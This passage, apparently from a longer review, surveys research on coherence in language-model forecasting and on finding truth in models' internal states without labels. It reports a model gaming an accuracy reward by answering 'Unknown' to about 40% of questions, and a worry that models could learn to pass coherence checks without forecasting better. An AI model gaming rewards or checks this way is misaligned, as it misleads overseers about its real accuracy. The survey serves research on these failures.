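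Averaging the answers gives 0.905, which is closer to the truth than 0.97 and has a better expected Brier score than a random pick. But 0.905 is also just over the 90% threshold, so the system answers yes and loses 30.6 cents. Over all 1,000 worlds, averaging reduced Jev's losses compared with a random pick but did slightly worse than always using the yes-or-no question.

### Training for coherence

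Training a model on outcomes can improve its coherence even when coherence is not the goal. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) generated about 50,000 forecasting questions from news articles and trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on them, rewarding correct answers and well-judged confidence. They then ran the checks of Paleka and colleagues on questions about events up to 2028. Results improved on most checks but got worse on negation. The size of the overall improvement is unclear because the main text gives 44% for the arbitrage measure and 19% for the other, while an appendix gives 15% and 4%.

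Rewards for accuracy can have trivial solutions too. When Chandak and colleagues used only a version of the Brier score for open-ended answers as the reward, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence to about 40% of the questions, which earned it neither a reward nor a penalty. Adding a separate reward for correct answers reduced this to about 4%.

Others want to train for coherence directly. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should optimize models for self-consistency in general. They attribute several common failures, including confident errors and incomplete logical generalization, to specifying and judging each output separately. Andrews proposes penalizing a model during training according to how incoherent it is, which can be measured without knowing the correct answers. Paleka and colleagues think a model trained on such a penalty might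 learn to pass the checks without becoming a better forecaster. They suggest having an opponent search for new checks that the model is likely to fail.

Dragonevskiy's experiments show how removing incoherence can go wrong. He trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on facts while penalizing it by the profit a trader could guarantee from its answers. The trader could bet on a statement and its negation, or on the same statement in two formats. The typical profit from negations fell from 0.237 to 0.003, but two of the four training runs collapsed, and the model's accuracy on questions that required a chain of comparisons dropped to chance. In one kind of collapse, the model answered 50% to everything. In the other, it gave extreme probabilities that were consistent with each other but no longer related to the truth.

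He then added a second penalty, the squared error on statements whose truth was known. In ten new runs, the typical profit from negations fell to 0.0015. Accuracy on new facts averaged 85%, compared with 83% for models trained on the facts alone, and eight of the ten runs met his standard for stability. Even without a trader, the added penalty cut the profit from negations by more than half, but disagreements between formats declined only when the trader took part.

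The method was less stable on a model with seven billion parameters. The profit from negations fell to zero, but in one of four runs the accuracy on facts fell to 51%, about the same as guessing. Before this training, the larger model's answers had looked almost perfectly coherent on most checks, but nearly all of them were close to 0 or 1, even those about invented people and places that it couldn't have known anything about.

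Coherence training seems to need some known truths to work, and people judging superhuman systems may have few of them. It could still be useful if known truths about easy questions made the model's answers to hard ones more truthful, but Dragonevskiy's experiments used only simple facts, so they can't show whether this happens.

Coherence is a more reliable guide to correctness when a problem has only one coherent answer. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) gave models invented classes of proteins, the initial probability of each class, and the information needed to work out how likely every test result was. Those numbers determine the correct updated probabilities, so any mistake in updating makes the answer wrong. Without step-by-step reasoning, language models generally broke Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models calculated the correct probabilities exactly in the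 simpler cases and stayed consistent over more than ten test results. When they could run code, they also came close to the correct probabilities in cases that have no exact formula. Most real forecasting questions don't supply the numbers needed for this kind of calculation.

### Looking for the truth inside a model

Researchers have also used negation consistency to search for knowledge in a model's internal states, as Li and colleagues mention. A model trained to imitate human writing may repeat a common misconception even if its internal states represent the claim as false. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Collin Burns and colleagues tried to find such a representation without giving their method any correct answers.

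They gave a model each yes-or-no question twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no", and recorded the numbers that the network computed internally. A simple classifier, called a probe, turned each set of numbers into a value between 0 and 1. Write p⁺ for the value with "yes" and p⁻ for the value with "no". Burns and colleagues chose the probe that made the average of

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

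as small as possible. The first term is zero when the two values add up to 1, as the probabilities of a claim and its negation should. The second excludes the trivial solution of 0.5 and 0.5, because it is zero only when one of the values is zero.

Across six models and ten data sets, the probes were about four percentage points more accurate on average than the models' own answers. Even a perfect probe of this kind doesn't show which of its two labels means "true", since swapping the labels throughout leaves the total at zero. One question with a known answer could settle this for the whole probe.

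Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues describe a deeper problem in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023). For any feature that a question either has or lacks, such as mentioning a banana, let h be 1 if the question has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. If a probe has p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h, the first term is (h + 1 − h − 1)² = 0. The second is also zero, because either h or 1 − h is zero. So a probe for any such feature satisfies the condition perfectly.

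The proof resembles Kato's argument that more questions can't show which answer is wrong. In both cases, the logical relations limit how the answers can fit together but don't determine what the answers are about.

The proof allows any probe, but Burns and colleagues used a very simple kind that can pick up only features that stand out in the network's internal numbers. A defender of the method can therefore argue that it will still find truth if truth stands out more than anything else. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding one of two random words to the end of each question, and the probes often learned to detect which word had been added. When they added a fictional character's opinion, the probes often learned to detect that opinion.

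In 2024, Walter Laurito and colleagues proposed a way to remove such distractions. They sort the internal numbers into clusters and adjust each cluster separately, so that a feature like the random word no longer stands out. This helped the probes find the intended answers, but the researchers say it doesn't separate the knowledge stored in a model from what a character the model is simulating would say.

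In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues looked for consistency among labels instead of internal numbers. Their method searches for labels, such as "true" and "false" for a list of claims, that don't contradict each other and that the model can predict from one another. The ban on contradictions helps exclude another trivial solution, giving every claim the same label. Models trained on the resulting labels did as well as models trained on the correct ones in tests of mathematics and common misconceptions. The method failed to recover an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun, because nothing led the model to sort poems that way.
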